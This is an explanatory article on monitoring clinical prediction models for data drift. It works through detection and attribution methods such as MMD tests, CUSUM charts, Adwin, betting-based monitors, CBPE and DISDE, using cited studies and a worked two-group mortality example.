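A shift is detectable if a test can distinguish the new data from the old, and harmful if it makes predictions or decisions worse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed that a shift can be detectable without being harmful, using two public neural networks that read chest X-rays. Each network describes an image with 1,024 internal numbers and calculates its outputs as weighted sums of them. The researchers changed the internal numbers only in directions that cancel out in those sums, so the outputs and the accuracy stayed the same. An MMD test on a PCA summary of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six experiments, while the same test on the outputs raised none.

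They also distorted the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The test on the internal numbers raised an alarm for 97% of the distortions and the test on outputs for 52%. Which signal best predicted the harm to the model's performance depended on how that harm was measured. The size of the PCA signal predicted the increase in Brier loss no better than assuming an average increase every time. The shift in the average predicted probability did better, with a typical error of 0.007 compared with 0.015. For losses in AUROC, however, the PCA-based MMD did best.

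The distortions were artificial, and both networks scored below the researchers' own minimum AUROC of 0.75. An exploratory repeat with two better networks showed the same difference between detectable and harmful changes.

Hospitals should monitor inputs as well as outputs. Badea and colleagues changed the internal numbers but kept the patients and their diagnoses the same, so unchanged outputs guaranteed unchanged accuracy. In a hospital, new patients can have different outcomes even when the outputs stay the same. In the diabetes example above, the true risk rose although no prediction changed, and only a test on the inputs would have raised an alarm.

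A detected shift can also look harmless when performance is averaged across findings or diagnostic groups. Kore and colleagues found that the average AUROC of their chest X-ray model stayed stable through the first wave of COVID-19, although their detector responded to the wave after some delay. In their simulated shifts, average scores across 14 findings changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. The Toronto losses were also concentrated in particular diagnostic groups.

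An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ and give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, the standard correction for a population change. This doesn't help, because the second hospital uses different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient. The investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from banking. If a new lender runs a credit check on everyone for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's ability to pay has changed.

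The first step after an alarm is therefore to check for coding and measurement changes, for example by consulting the hospital's dated list of changes and examining columns that don't depend on the suspect test or code. If these checks don't explain the alarm, the hospital has to collect outcomes. Where outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain, Kore and colleagues propose using drift alarms to decide when to collect them, so that a hospital pays for a full evaluation only when its patients or records have changed. But a hospital that evaluates its model only after an alarm would miss the fall in the older group's risk, so it also needs some evaluations on a fixed schedule.

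## Detecting lost performance as outcomes arrive

Once a hospital knows which patients died or came back, it can compare predictions with outcomes. The simplest rule, from Guan and colleagues, is to raise an alarm when a chosen performance measure falls more than a set margin below its value at validation.

The rule is only as good as the measure it tracks. In the two-group example, the Brier loss was 0.081 at the start and 0.080 after a better treatment had made the older group's predictions wrong, so the rule would not have triggered an alert. A measure can also worsen sharply while the model works about as well as before on the original kind of patient. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. They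 tracked how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year but jumped to 136 in February 2021, after the hospital had begun to run the model on a much broader range of patients. Among the original kind of patient, the median was still 22.

Detectors designed for risk predictions often monitor calibration instead, which in the two-group example fails only when the older group's risk falls.

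### How many outcomes a monitor needs

With the better treatment, the model predicts a death rate of 12.5%, but the true rate is 8.5%. The observed rate in a sample of n patients varies by chance with a standard error of √(0.085 · 0.915/n), which is 2.8 percentage points for 100 patients and 0.9 for 1,000. Chance could therefore easily explain the four-point gap with 100 patients, where it is about 1.4 standard errors, but not with 1,000, where it is about 4.5.

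A single test at the 5% level needs about 470 patients to detect this gap four times out of five. At 75 patients a fortnight, the average for one hospital in the Toronto study, collecting them takes three months. Testing only the older group would be quicker. Its gap is eight points, so 175 older patients would be enough, and they arrive among the first 350 admissions. But the hospital doesn't know in advance which group will change, and each extra group it tests adds false alarms.

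Davis and colleagues (2022) suggest that small hospitals pool their data through health information exchanges, because each may have too little data to tell drift from noise on its own. But with 100,000 patients, a gap of 0.3 points would be statistically significant and yet change hardly any decisions. Davis and colleagues also argue that miscalibration does the most harm near the risk at which doctors act, and that nobody has yet settled how to account for this in a drift detector.

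### A calibration curve that moves with each patient

In 2020 Davis and others published a detector for calibration drift that processes patients one at a time. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the detector works and applies it to ten years of surgical data.

The detector first maintains a calibration curve, which converts a predicted risk into the risk that recent outcomes suggest. In its simplest form the curve applies an intercept a and a slope b to the log-odds of the predicted risk, as recalibration does. With a = 0 and b = 1, the curve agrees with the model. Each time an outcome y arrives, the detector nudges both numbers towards it. If c is the curve's current value for that patient and η is a small step size, then

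a becomes a + η(y − c), and b becomes b + η(y − c) · log-odds of predicted risk.

This is online stochastic gradient descent. If an older patient with a predicted risk of 20% survives, a step size of 0.01 lowers the curve's value at 20% to 19.9%. If the patient dies, the value rises to 20.4%. When one patient in five dies, these movements cancel. When the true risk falls to 12%, there are too few deaths to balance the survivors, so the curve falls towards 12%. The actual detector also uses a method called Adam to regulate how fast the curve moves.

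Next, the detector records the distance between each new patient's prediction and the curve. These errors start near zero. In the two-group example, they would settle at about 0.08 for older patients and zero for younger ones, for an average of 0.04.

An algorithm called Adwin, short for adaptive windowing, then looks for a rise in the stream. It keeps a window of recent errors and considers every point s at which it could cut the window in two. *One or two things we know about concept drift*, a 2024 survey, gives the score as

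d = max |mean after s − mean before s|, over all cuts s,

with an adjustment for how much the values vary. If the largest difference is too big to be chance, Adwin raises an alarm and places the change at that cut. It then drops the older part of the window, as *Driftage* explains, and keeps the newer part. Davis's version is one-sided, so it raises an alarm only if errors have grown.

The newer part of the window is also the training data for the repair. A statistical procedure uses this data to compare four options: leaving the model alone, correcting the intercept, correcting the intercept and slope, or fitting a more flexible calibration curve. It selects the smallest change that improves the predictions. The repair needs data from after the drift began, and most of the data in these windows met that requirement when the developers tested the detector on simulated drift.

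A window that contains only recent patients may be too small to give stable estimates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* uses sample-size formulas and tuning to choose a sliding window of 2,000 patients for updating a COVID-19 model. A window of that size protects against unstable estimates, but after a sudden change, most of the patients in it are outdated until about 1,000 new ones have arrived.

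#### Ten years of operations on US veterans

Davis and colleagues trained three random forests on operations at US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2013. The models predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The researchers then ran the detector over 1,567,321 operations from 2014 to 2023 and let it update the models.

| Outcome | Rate, 2014–2023 | Recalibrations | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
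| Death | 1.0% | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 8.5% | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

Twelve updates across three models in ten years is much less work than the monthly retraining that suited the children's hospital in Perth. The updates kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated but didn't restore their original accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly at a fixed threshold). The readmission model's performance had drifted most. Updating restored its calibration and accuracy, but it caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013.

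Nobody knows when drift began in these data, so the counts don't show how many alarms were late or false. Some of the 2014 alarms may have had little to do with drift, because the pneumonia model already predicted about 8% too many cases on held-out patients from 2013.

The detector also monitored only the whole population, which was 91% men. Calibration of the original pneumonia model worsened for men and stayed stable for women, and the updates mainly helped men. Over the decade, the same model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for white patients. Updating improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.

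The speed of detection also depends on the number of outcomes. The national data contained about four deaths a day. A hospital with a hundredth of the operations would see one roughly every three and a half weeks, so its calibration curve would need years of data to show what the national curve showed in a month.

### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

Since the 1950s, industrial engineers have detected small, lasting changes with the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up weak evidence from successive observations. In 2000, Steiner and others adapted it to surgery by adjusting for how ill each patient was. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) extends this risk-adjusted chart to calibration in general.

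The analyst first decides what kind of miscalibration would matter, for instance that the true odds are half the predicted odds. Each outcome then adds a step to the chart:

W = ln(probability of this outcome if the odds are halved ÷ its probability if the model is right)

S_new = max(0, S_old + W)

Halving the odds turns a predicted 20% into 11.1% and a predicted 5% into 2.6%. The steps in the two-group example, with equal numbers of younger and older patients, are as follows.

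| | Patient survives | Patient dies | Average step, model right | Average step, older risk 12% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger, predicted 5% | +0.025 | −0.668 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| Older, predicted 20% | +0.105 | −0.588 | −0.033 | +0.022 |
| All patients | | | −0.021 | +0.006 |

While the model's predictions are correct, the steps are negative on average, and the chart stays near zero because S cannot be negative. Once the older group's risk falls, the chart climbs by about 6 per 1,000 patients. A chart for older patients alone would climb by about 11 over the same 1,000 admissions, because the younger patients, whose predictions are still correct, would no longer lower it.

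The remaining choice is the limit above which the chart raises an alarm. A fixed limit would give more false alarms in some months than in others, because the size of the steps depends on the patients' risks. Franck and colleagues recalculate the limit at every time point. They simulate 5,000 sets of outcomes, assuming the predictions are right, add each simulated step to a simulated chart that has not yet raised an alarm, and set the limit so that a fraction α of the simulated charts exceed it. With α = 0.005, a calibrated model should average 200 time points between false alarms.

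In the simulations, the chart took an average of between 205 and 234 time points to raise an alarm when predictions were calibrated. For a hospital that updates the chart daily, that would mean a false alarm about twice a year. Halving or doubling the true odds, or making the predictions too moderate or too extreme, shortened the average to between 14 and 43 time points.

Detection in a hospital is likely to be slower than these figures suggest. Franck and colleagues drew predicted risks evenly between 0 and 1, but most patients in a hospital table have low risks, and their outcomes provide less evidence of a change. When the true odds are half the predicted odds, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% moves the chart by an average of 0.057, about seven times as much as a patient with a predicted risk of 5%. The other test used photographs and a network trained to tell vehicles from animals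 without any pictures of planes or birds. The chart raised no alarm over the first 8,000 pictures, then raised one after 47 pictures of planes and birds.

The 2020 detector needs only predictions and outcomes, and the surgical study used it on random forests, although Franck and colleagues write that it works only for logistic regression. The CUSUM needs only the same inputs, but no study here compares the two on the same patients.

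### Limiting false alarms for as long as monitoring lasts

Repeating an ordinary test every day eventually produces false alarms, as Singh showed for tests on inputs. The CUSUM with moving limits controls how often they happen, but it will still raise one over enough years. A newer family of methods limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital checks.

These methods treat monitoring as a series of bets against the model. The bettor's capital starts at 1 and is multiplied after each outcome by the ratio inside the logarithm above. For older patients, the multiplier is 1.11 when the patient survives and 0.56 when the patient dies. If the model is right, the average multiplier for these patients is 0.8 · 1.11 + 0.2 · 0.56 = 1, so the bets are fair and the capital has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the capital ever reaching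 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at 20 keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at or below 5%.

In the two-group example, the capital would reach 20 after about 470 patients on average if the betting began on the day the older group's risk fell. If the betting began 1,000 patients earlier, while the model was still calibrated, the capital would typically shrink to less than a billionth of its starting value before the risk fell, so the alarm would come far too late.

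*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) deals with this by splitting the capital among bets that start at every possible time. The bet that starts at observation τ receives a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)), and the shares sum to 1. This preserves the guarantee but makes late changes harder to detect. A bet that starts at the thousandth patient receives about a millionth of the capital and would have to grow 20-million-fold to raise an alarm by itself.

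Farran's PITMonitor also doesn't require the analyst to specify in advance what miscalibration would look like. For each case, it records where the outcome fell within the predicted distribution, for example at the 90th percentile, and ranks that position among all earlier ones. As long as the model's calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely, even if the model has always been somewhat miscalibrated. The monitor uses past ranks to estimate which ones have become too common and bets on those.

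Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change and 189 for a gradual one, but 1,919 for a change that began in one part of the data and spread. Adwin did better, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and average delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases. However, its low false-alarm rate was measured on streams of this length, and its statistical guarantee covers a single window and weakens as the stream grows.

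In the same experiment, the results depended heavily on where the alarm limit was set. The Page–Hinkley test (the machine-learning name for a CUSUM, as Franck and colleagues point out) raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams with its software's default settings.

Farran's streams had a continuous outcome and no seasonal variation. A yes-or-no outcome provides less information per case, and a regular winter change in calibration would violate the assumption behind the monitor's guarantee. The monitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves. For a hospital that can investigate one or two false alarms a year, the CUSUM's known false-alarm rate is probably enough, and a simple chart is easier to explain to the staff who must respond to it.

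### Late, missing and altered outcomes

All these detectors treat the recorded outcome as the truth. They also can't be used until the outcome is known, and a hospital that tries to avoid this delay can get misleading results. Suppose 1,000 patients have surgery on the same day and 10 die within 30 days, five of them in the first ten days. On day 10, the hospital knows of five deaths, and no other patient's 30-day outcome is final. Counting everyone else as a survivor gives a death rate of 0.5%, half the true figure. Counting only patients with a final outcome gives 100%. The safe course is to wait until 30 days have passed for the whole group, which is why the surgical study left out the last quarter of 2023. For a one-year outcome, such as the suicide attempts in the ADAPT study, the wait is a year.

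Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period". The wait adds to the time a hospital needs to see enough patients. With a 30-day outcome and 75 patients a fortnight, the hospital would need about four months to reliably detect the fall in the older group's risk.

Some outcomes never appear in a hospital's records. Davis, Walsh and Matheny also followed LACE+, a readmission score that Vanderbilt uses to judge its quality of care, from 2018 to early 2022. They warn that they may have undercounted readmissions because patients can return to a different hospital. If one readmission in ten happens elsewhere, a perfectly calibrated model will seem to overpredict readmissions by 11%. A constant share of missed readmissions doesn't affect drift detection, but if a new hospital opened nearby, that share would rise and the change would look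 like drift.

The ratio of observed to predicted readmissions at Vanderbilt may have begun to fall in the last year of the researchers' data. They note that this could mean care improved or the model became less accurate. If the hospital uses the ratio to measure quality of care, the fall may reflect the improvement it hoped for, and recalibrating the model would hide that improvement.

Outcomes are hardest to use when the model has changed them. If doctors prevent the events it predicts, a CUSUM for overprediction will raise an alarm because the model succeeded. Monitoring only untreated patients can also cause a false alarm, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose that, among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, doctors treat those who look worst, and 30% of the untreated patients have the event. The model then seems to overpredict by ten percentage points, even if 40% of the whole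 group would have had the event without treatment.

Monitoring can still work if doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way, because the ten-point gap then stays constant and a change in it indicates drift. It can also work if the recorded inputs capture everything that guides their choice, because untreated patients are then a fair sample of all patients with the same inputs. Neither condition can be relied on over several years. As doctors come to trust a model, they may treat nearly everyone it flags, leaving few untreated high-risk patients whose outcomes could show that the model has become inaccurate.

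Retraining a model on outcomes that doctors changed by acting on predictions can do more damage than leaving the model alone. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports simulations by Vaid and colleagues using 130,000 critical care admissions. After one retraining, a mortality model set to catch 90% of deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged). A mortality model built after a kidney injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15%. These simulations show that the damage can be large, but not how often it occurs. An alarm from an outcome monitor is therefore a reason to check how doctors used the predictions before retraining the model.

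### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

While waiting for outcomes, some organizations estimate a model's performance from its predictions. The best-known method is confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), from the monitoring company NannyML. It treats each predicted risk as the true risk and calculates the model's expected performance from these risks.

For the Brier loss, the calculation is short. A patient with predicted risk f has the event with probability f, which gives a loss of (1 − f)², and otherwise the loss is f². The expected loss is f(1 − f). In the two-group example, after the mix has moved to 50/50, the estimate is

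0.5 · 0.05 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.20 · 0.80 = 0.10375.

Similar reasoning gives estimates for the AUROC, for accuracy, or for the share of flagged patients who will have the outcome.

| | Estimated from predictions | True, after the mix moves | True, after the older group's risk falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths per 1,000 | 125 | 125 | 85 |
| Brier loss | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.080 |
| AUROC | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.613 |

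For the pure population change, the estimates are exactly right, and the hospital has them on the day the patients arrive. This is an advantage over tests on inputs, which show only that the mix has changed.

When the older group's risk falls, the estimates do not change. The true Brier loss is now 0.07975, so the estimated Brier loss is too pessimistic, and the estimated AUROC is too optimistic. If the older group's risk had risen to 30%, the true Brier loss would have been 0.134, and the estimate would not have shown the deterioration. Solozobov describes the problem as circular because the method depends on calibration, which a relationship change destroys just when the hospital most needs a reliable estimate.

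CBPE can also fail when the relationship doesn't change. In the earlier example, where half of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have diabetes, CBPE estimates a Brier loss of 0.090, which is correct for that mix. If patients with diabetes become 80% of the group, the true loss rises to 0.114 but the estimate stays at 0.090. CBPE therefore requires a model that is calibrated within every group whose share might grow.

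Outside medicine, Solozobov's experiment tested a different set of label-free signals on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The combined signal detected every change that involved the inputs but missed the change that affected only the link between inputs and fraud.

A hospital that uses CBPE should store the estimates and check them when the outcomes come in.

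## Dividing a performance change between different patients and different outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital can see how much a model's average loss has changed, but not whether different patients or different outcomes caused the change. To divide the change between these two causes, the hospital also needs the average loss the model would have had on the new patients if the risk for each patient record had stayed the same. That situation never occurred, so analysts have to estimate the loss.

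### Changing the patients first, then their risks

Let Z0(x) be the model's expected loss in the old period for patients with recorded inputs x, and Z1(x) the same quantity in the new period. E0 stands for an average over the old patients and E1 for an average over the new ones. The mean loss is then E0[Z0] in the old period and E1[Z1] in the new one, and the missing figure is E1[Z0]. Adding and subtracting it gives

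E1[Z1] − E0[Z0] = (E1[Z0] − E0[Z0]) + E1[Z1 − Z0].

The bracketed term changes the patients but keeps the link between records and outcomes fixed, so it measures the population change. The last term compares the old and new links on the same new patients, so it measures the relationship change. The model is fixed, so model change contributes to neither term. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from this equation, and the other methods below are variations on it.

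In the two-group example, the expected Brier loss for a younger patient is 0.0475 throughout. For an older patient it is 0.160 at the start and 0.112 after the better treatment. The terms are

- population: (0.5 · 0.0475 + 0.5 · 0.160) − (0.7 · 0.0475 + 0.3 · 0.160) = +0.0225
- relationship: 0.5 · (0.112 − 0.160) = −0.0240

The two changes add up to −0.0015, the fall from 0.08125 to 0.07975. Each is about fifteen times as large as this total, but they have opposite signs and almost cancel.

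The signs of these terms are easy to misread. The relationship term is negative, meaning a lower Brier loss, even though the model now overstates older patients' risk by 8 percentage points. The chance part of the loss contributes −0.0272 to the term's total of −0.0240, and the model's new error contributes +0.0032. The population term is positive but doesn't indicate a fault in the model. It comes entirely from the chance part, since the model's predictions were still correct for both groups after the patient mix changed.

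The equation works for any quantity an analyst can calculate for each patient and average. If prediction minus outcome replaces the Brier loss, the population term is zero and the relationship term is +0.04, or 40 too many predicted deaths per 1,000 patients. A hospital that relies on the predicted risks should split this quantity, as well as the loss, into the two terms.

The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so it isn't an average of this kind, but the same intermediate step can be used. In the example, both changes lower the AUROC, so the relationship change looks harmful by AUROC but helpful by Brier loss.

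### Why the order matters

An analyst could just as well change the risks first, among the old patients, and then change the patients.

| Brier loss | Population | Relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients first | +0.0225 | −0.0240 |
| Risks first | +0.0129 | −0.0144 |
| Average of the two orders | +0.0177 | −0.0192 |

Each row adds up to −0.0015. The first two rows differ by 0.0096 because the older group's share rose by 0.2 while its loss per patient fell by 0.048, and 0.2 · 0.048 = 0.0096. This 0.0096 arises only because both the share and the loss changed, and each order assigns all of it to whichever change comes second.

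Sometimes one change clearly happened first, which is a reason to put it first in the calculation. In the example, the patient mix changed before the treatment improved, so the hospital did pass through a period with a loss of 0.104, and "patients first" describes what its staff would have seen. If both had changed gradually over the same years, the choice of order would be a convention. The problem is worse when the terms are given as percentages of the total change, especially if they have opposite signs. With patients first, the population change is assigned −1,500% of the total.

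### Estimating a loss that nobody observed

With two groups, E1[Z0] is easy to calculate. The analyst weights each patient from the old period by their age group's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for younger patients and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for older ones. The weighted average loss is 0.10375, as expected.

With 100 columns, hardly any two patients have the same row, so analysts can't count shares this way. Instead, they train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, as in drift detection, and convert its probabilities into weights. Given equal numbers of old and new records, the classifier gives an older patient a 62.5% probability of coming from the new data. The odds are 0.625/0.375 = 1.67, the same weight as before.

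*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) shows how the method should behave, using simulated loans rather than patients. It measures discrimination by the largest gap between the score distributions of customers who default and those who repay. In one scenario, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of customers, and the gap shrank from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old customers to match the new mix gave a gap of 20.7%, so the change in mix explained almost all of the loss. In the other scenario, the customers stayed the same but the gap shrank from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting gave 75.4%, so the mix explained none of the loss.

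In the second scenario, the old and new customers had identical distributions, so a classifier tested on held-back records should have had an AUROC close to 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.644, which the paper calls close to uninformative. The classifier had probably learned some noise, and noisy weights can distort the answer, although they had little effect here.

### Comparing only where the periods overlap

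No weighting can create patients who are missing from the old data. If a hospital opens a children's ward, its old records contain no outcomes for children, and nobody can tell whether children's risks have changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing risks only among kinds of patient who are reasonably common in both periods. With p(x) and q(x) for the old and new frequencies of a row, their method, DISDE, defines a shared population

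s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x)).

The analyst weights each old record by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new record by the probability that it is old. Records that the classifier can date with confidence therefore count for little. The change in loss then has three terms:

- from the old patients to the shared population, with the old risks
- from the old risks to the new ones, within the shared population
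- from the shared population to the new patients, with the new risks

In the two-group example, the shared population is 61% younger and 39% older, and the terms are +0.0103, −0.0188 and +0.0070. The relationship term lies between the values given by the two orders in the table, so DISDE offers another convention, not a true value. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two population terms can also be somewhat arbitrary, but they found that other reasonable definitions of the shared population led to similar conclusions.

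One test of DISDE used 2018 US census data and compared states and age groups instead of years. The model predicted whether a person had a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right for 70% of people there and 61% of people in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and employment. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without training on any outcomes from Maryland.

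Two further experiments concerned age. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under did badly on the general population, and DISDE attributed most of the drop to the third term, which covers people missing from the training data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other experiment, young people were overrepresented in the training data, and the first term was larger. Reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. These are good demonstrations, but the researchers had constructed each shift and knew what result DISDE should give.

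DISDE's one test across years used satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onward. The model was a neural network trained with a popular technique that makes its internal features look alike in both periods. DISDE showed that the technique reduced the performance loss from changed features but increased the loss from a changed link between those features and land use, so the model did no better overall. A clinical model trained to make the features of old and new patients look alike could fail in the same way.

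### Assigning the change to particular columns

A hospital also wants to know which column to investigate. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. If age affects vital signs and both affect death, the graph splits the data into three parts:

P(age) · P(vital signs | age) · P(death | age, vital signs).

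An analyst can switch each part from its old version to its new one separately, again by reweighting old records. Three parts can be switched in six orders. A part's Shapley value is the change in loss when it is switched, averaged over all the orders. The values add up to the total change, and a part that hasn't changed gets zero. With two parts, the Shapley values are those in the last row of the table above. Averaging treats the parts evenly, but it doesn't show the order in which they actually changed.

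The method requires a correct graph in which every variable is recorded. Zhang and colleagues show why with a linear model whose loss rises by exactly the same amount in two cases with different causes. In the first, X causes Y and the average of X changes. In the second, Y causes X and the average of Y changes.

Suppose a finding is present in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the rest, and sepsis doubles from 10% to 20% of patients. The Brier loss of a model that was correct at first rises from 0.062 to 0.101. The two-term equation attributes 0.016 of the rise to the population and 0.023 to the relationship between the finding and sepsis risk, because a patient with the finding now has a 67% risk instead of 47%. A graph with an arrow from sepsis to the finding attributes the whole 0.039 to the frequency of sepsis, because the finding is as common as before among patients with sepsis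 and among those without it. The equation correctly shows that the old predictions need changing, and the graph shows that the Bayes correction for a new outcome frequency is enough.

The causal direction between the features and the outcome also affects which performance measure should change. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), a change of patient mix in prognosis usually alters causes of the outcome, such as age. P(Y|X) stays the same, so a well-calibrated model remains calibrated, but its discrimination can change. In diagnosis, a change of patient mix usually alters how common the disease is, which preserves discrimination but worsens calibration. If neither measure changes, the two groups of patients may have been too similar to test the model.

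Evidence for this pattern comes from published validations of cardiovascular models in new settings, not from one hospital over time. Van Amsterdam found that discrimination varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, too few for a firm comparison.

#### Deaths in intensive care, from the Midwest to the South

Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts death in intensive care from vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data. They trained the model on patients from four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South, so the comparison is between places. They had removed some older patients from the Midwest data to create a known shift.

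Brier loss was 0.0366 higher in the South. The method assigned 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8% and shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 southern patients, alone or combined with the original data.

The result confirms that the method can find a planted age shift. The correct attribution for the other 70% of the gap is unknown, and the method's attribution depends on a causal graph that the researchers assumed based on earlier work. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the approach to scans and treats the annotation protocol and the scanner settings as separate parts. A hospital could similarly include laboratory equipment separately in a graph for tabular data if it recorded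 which device produced each result.

#### Readmissions among patients with heart failure

Few hospitals have a complete causal graph. The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) needs only a division of the inputs into baseline facts, such as age and sex, and everything else, such as diagnoses. Its first level splits the performance change into three terms, due to changes in the baseline facts, in the other inputs for patients with the same baseline facts, and in outcomes for patients with the same full record.

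The second level scores individual columns. For each one, the method assumes that only this column changed and that the other columns kept their earlier relationship to it. It then calculates how much of the variation in performance loss across patient groups this change would explain. The method still relies on a causal assumption about each column, but the score measures how well that assumption fits.

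The researchers applied this to a model that predicts readmission within 30 days at a large safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. They trained the model on the general patient population and tested it on patients with heart failure, with 3,750 records in each group, so the comparison is between groups of patients rather than years. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because the inputs differed between the groups.

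An ordinary test for differences in averages flagged nearly every column, which gave staff little idea where to start. The new method gave high scores to just two diagnosis groups: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients had reported current or past substance use. There was too little data to show which of the two groups mattered more.

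### Testing for harm in subgroups

Because an average can hide harm to one group, Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, looks for a harmed subgroup before it looks for a cause. The hospital first sets a minimum subgroup size and a minimum performance loss, below which it will ignore harm. SHIFT uses half the data to find the subgroup that seems worst affected and the other half to test whether the harm is real. It does this separately for population change and relationship change, since the two may harm different patients.

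If either test finds harm, SHIFT checks which columns could explain it. For each column, it assumes that a change in that column explains all the harm, and flags the column if the data do not contradict this assumption. This reverses the usual logic of a statistical test, so a flagged column is only a possible explanation. A small hospital may have too little data to contradict the assumption, so many columns could be flagged without good reason.

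Simulations suggest that even the first stage needs a lot of data. With 8,000 records from each source, SHIFT detected a harmful relationship change in a subgroup in only 56% of runs and a harmful population change in 94%. Maximum mean discrepancy detected them in 6% and 46% of runs, respectively.

Both of the main real-data tests compare places.

| | Hospital readmission | Public health insurance |
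| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on | Academic hospital, 7,468 records | Nebraska, 3,166 records |
| Applied to | Safety-net hospital, 6,515 records | Louisiana, 12,000 records |
| Average fall in accuracy | 6.1% | 13.7% |
| Subgroup found | 41.8% of new patients, accuracy down 15.4% | 50.6% of new people, accuracy down 19.4% |
| Main explanation flagged | Number of emergency visits | Demographic columns |

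The readmission result is more useful for hospitals. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both the population change and the relationship change. The researchers suspected that the column meant different things at the two hospitals, and found that the hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected it, the test for harm from population change was no longer significant. They don't report that the relationship change went away.

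A column that appears in both terms is a good clue to a measurement change, because a change in what staff record can alter both P(X) and P(Y|X). But a new treatment can also change both, so the clue isn't proof.

In the insurance test, the researchers updated the model only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic columns. This raised the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everyone. The 95% intervals overlap (0.728 to 0.768 for the targeted update and 0.710 to 0.750 for retraining on everyone), so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain. The advantage was larger among the people whom ordinary retraining had harmed, but the intervals there were very wide.

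Feng and colleagues had also studied insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, with a different model and sample. They too found a substantial relationship change, but identified annual income as its main source, not demographics. The results don't necessarily conflict, because each method can identify only the explanations the analyst includes, and Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, which their method doesn't score individually.

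The choice of loss matters as much here as in the original equation. SHIFT's tests used the share of people classified wrongly. In the two-group example, a model that predicts survival for everyone misclassifies 20% of older patients at the start and 12% after the better treatment, so SHIFT would find no harm. If the hospital used prediction minus outcome instead, predictions for the older group would be 8 percentage points too high on average, which SHIFT could flag.

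### Ten years of intensive care in Silesia

Studies that follow the same hospitals over time address drift more directly. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) examined 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in southern Poland between 2010 and 2020. The registry's definitions stayed the same, which removes one common source of measurement change. They split the admissions into five periods of equal size and tested whether each of 48 characteristics had the same association with death in every period.

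When examined one at a time, 22 associations changed. Much of this reflected a change in which patients were in the data. The number of units contributing patients had fallen from 29 to 15, and after adjustment for the unit, only 11 of the 22 associations still changed. Six of these, including those with cardiac arrest and severe sepsis, still changed after also adjusting for the patients' other characteristics.

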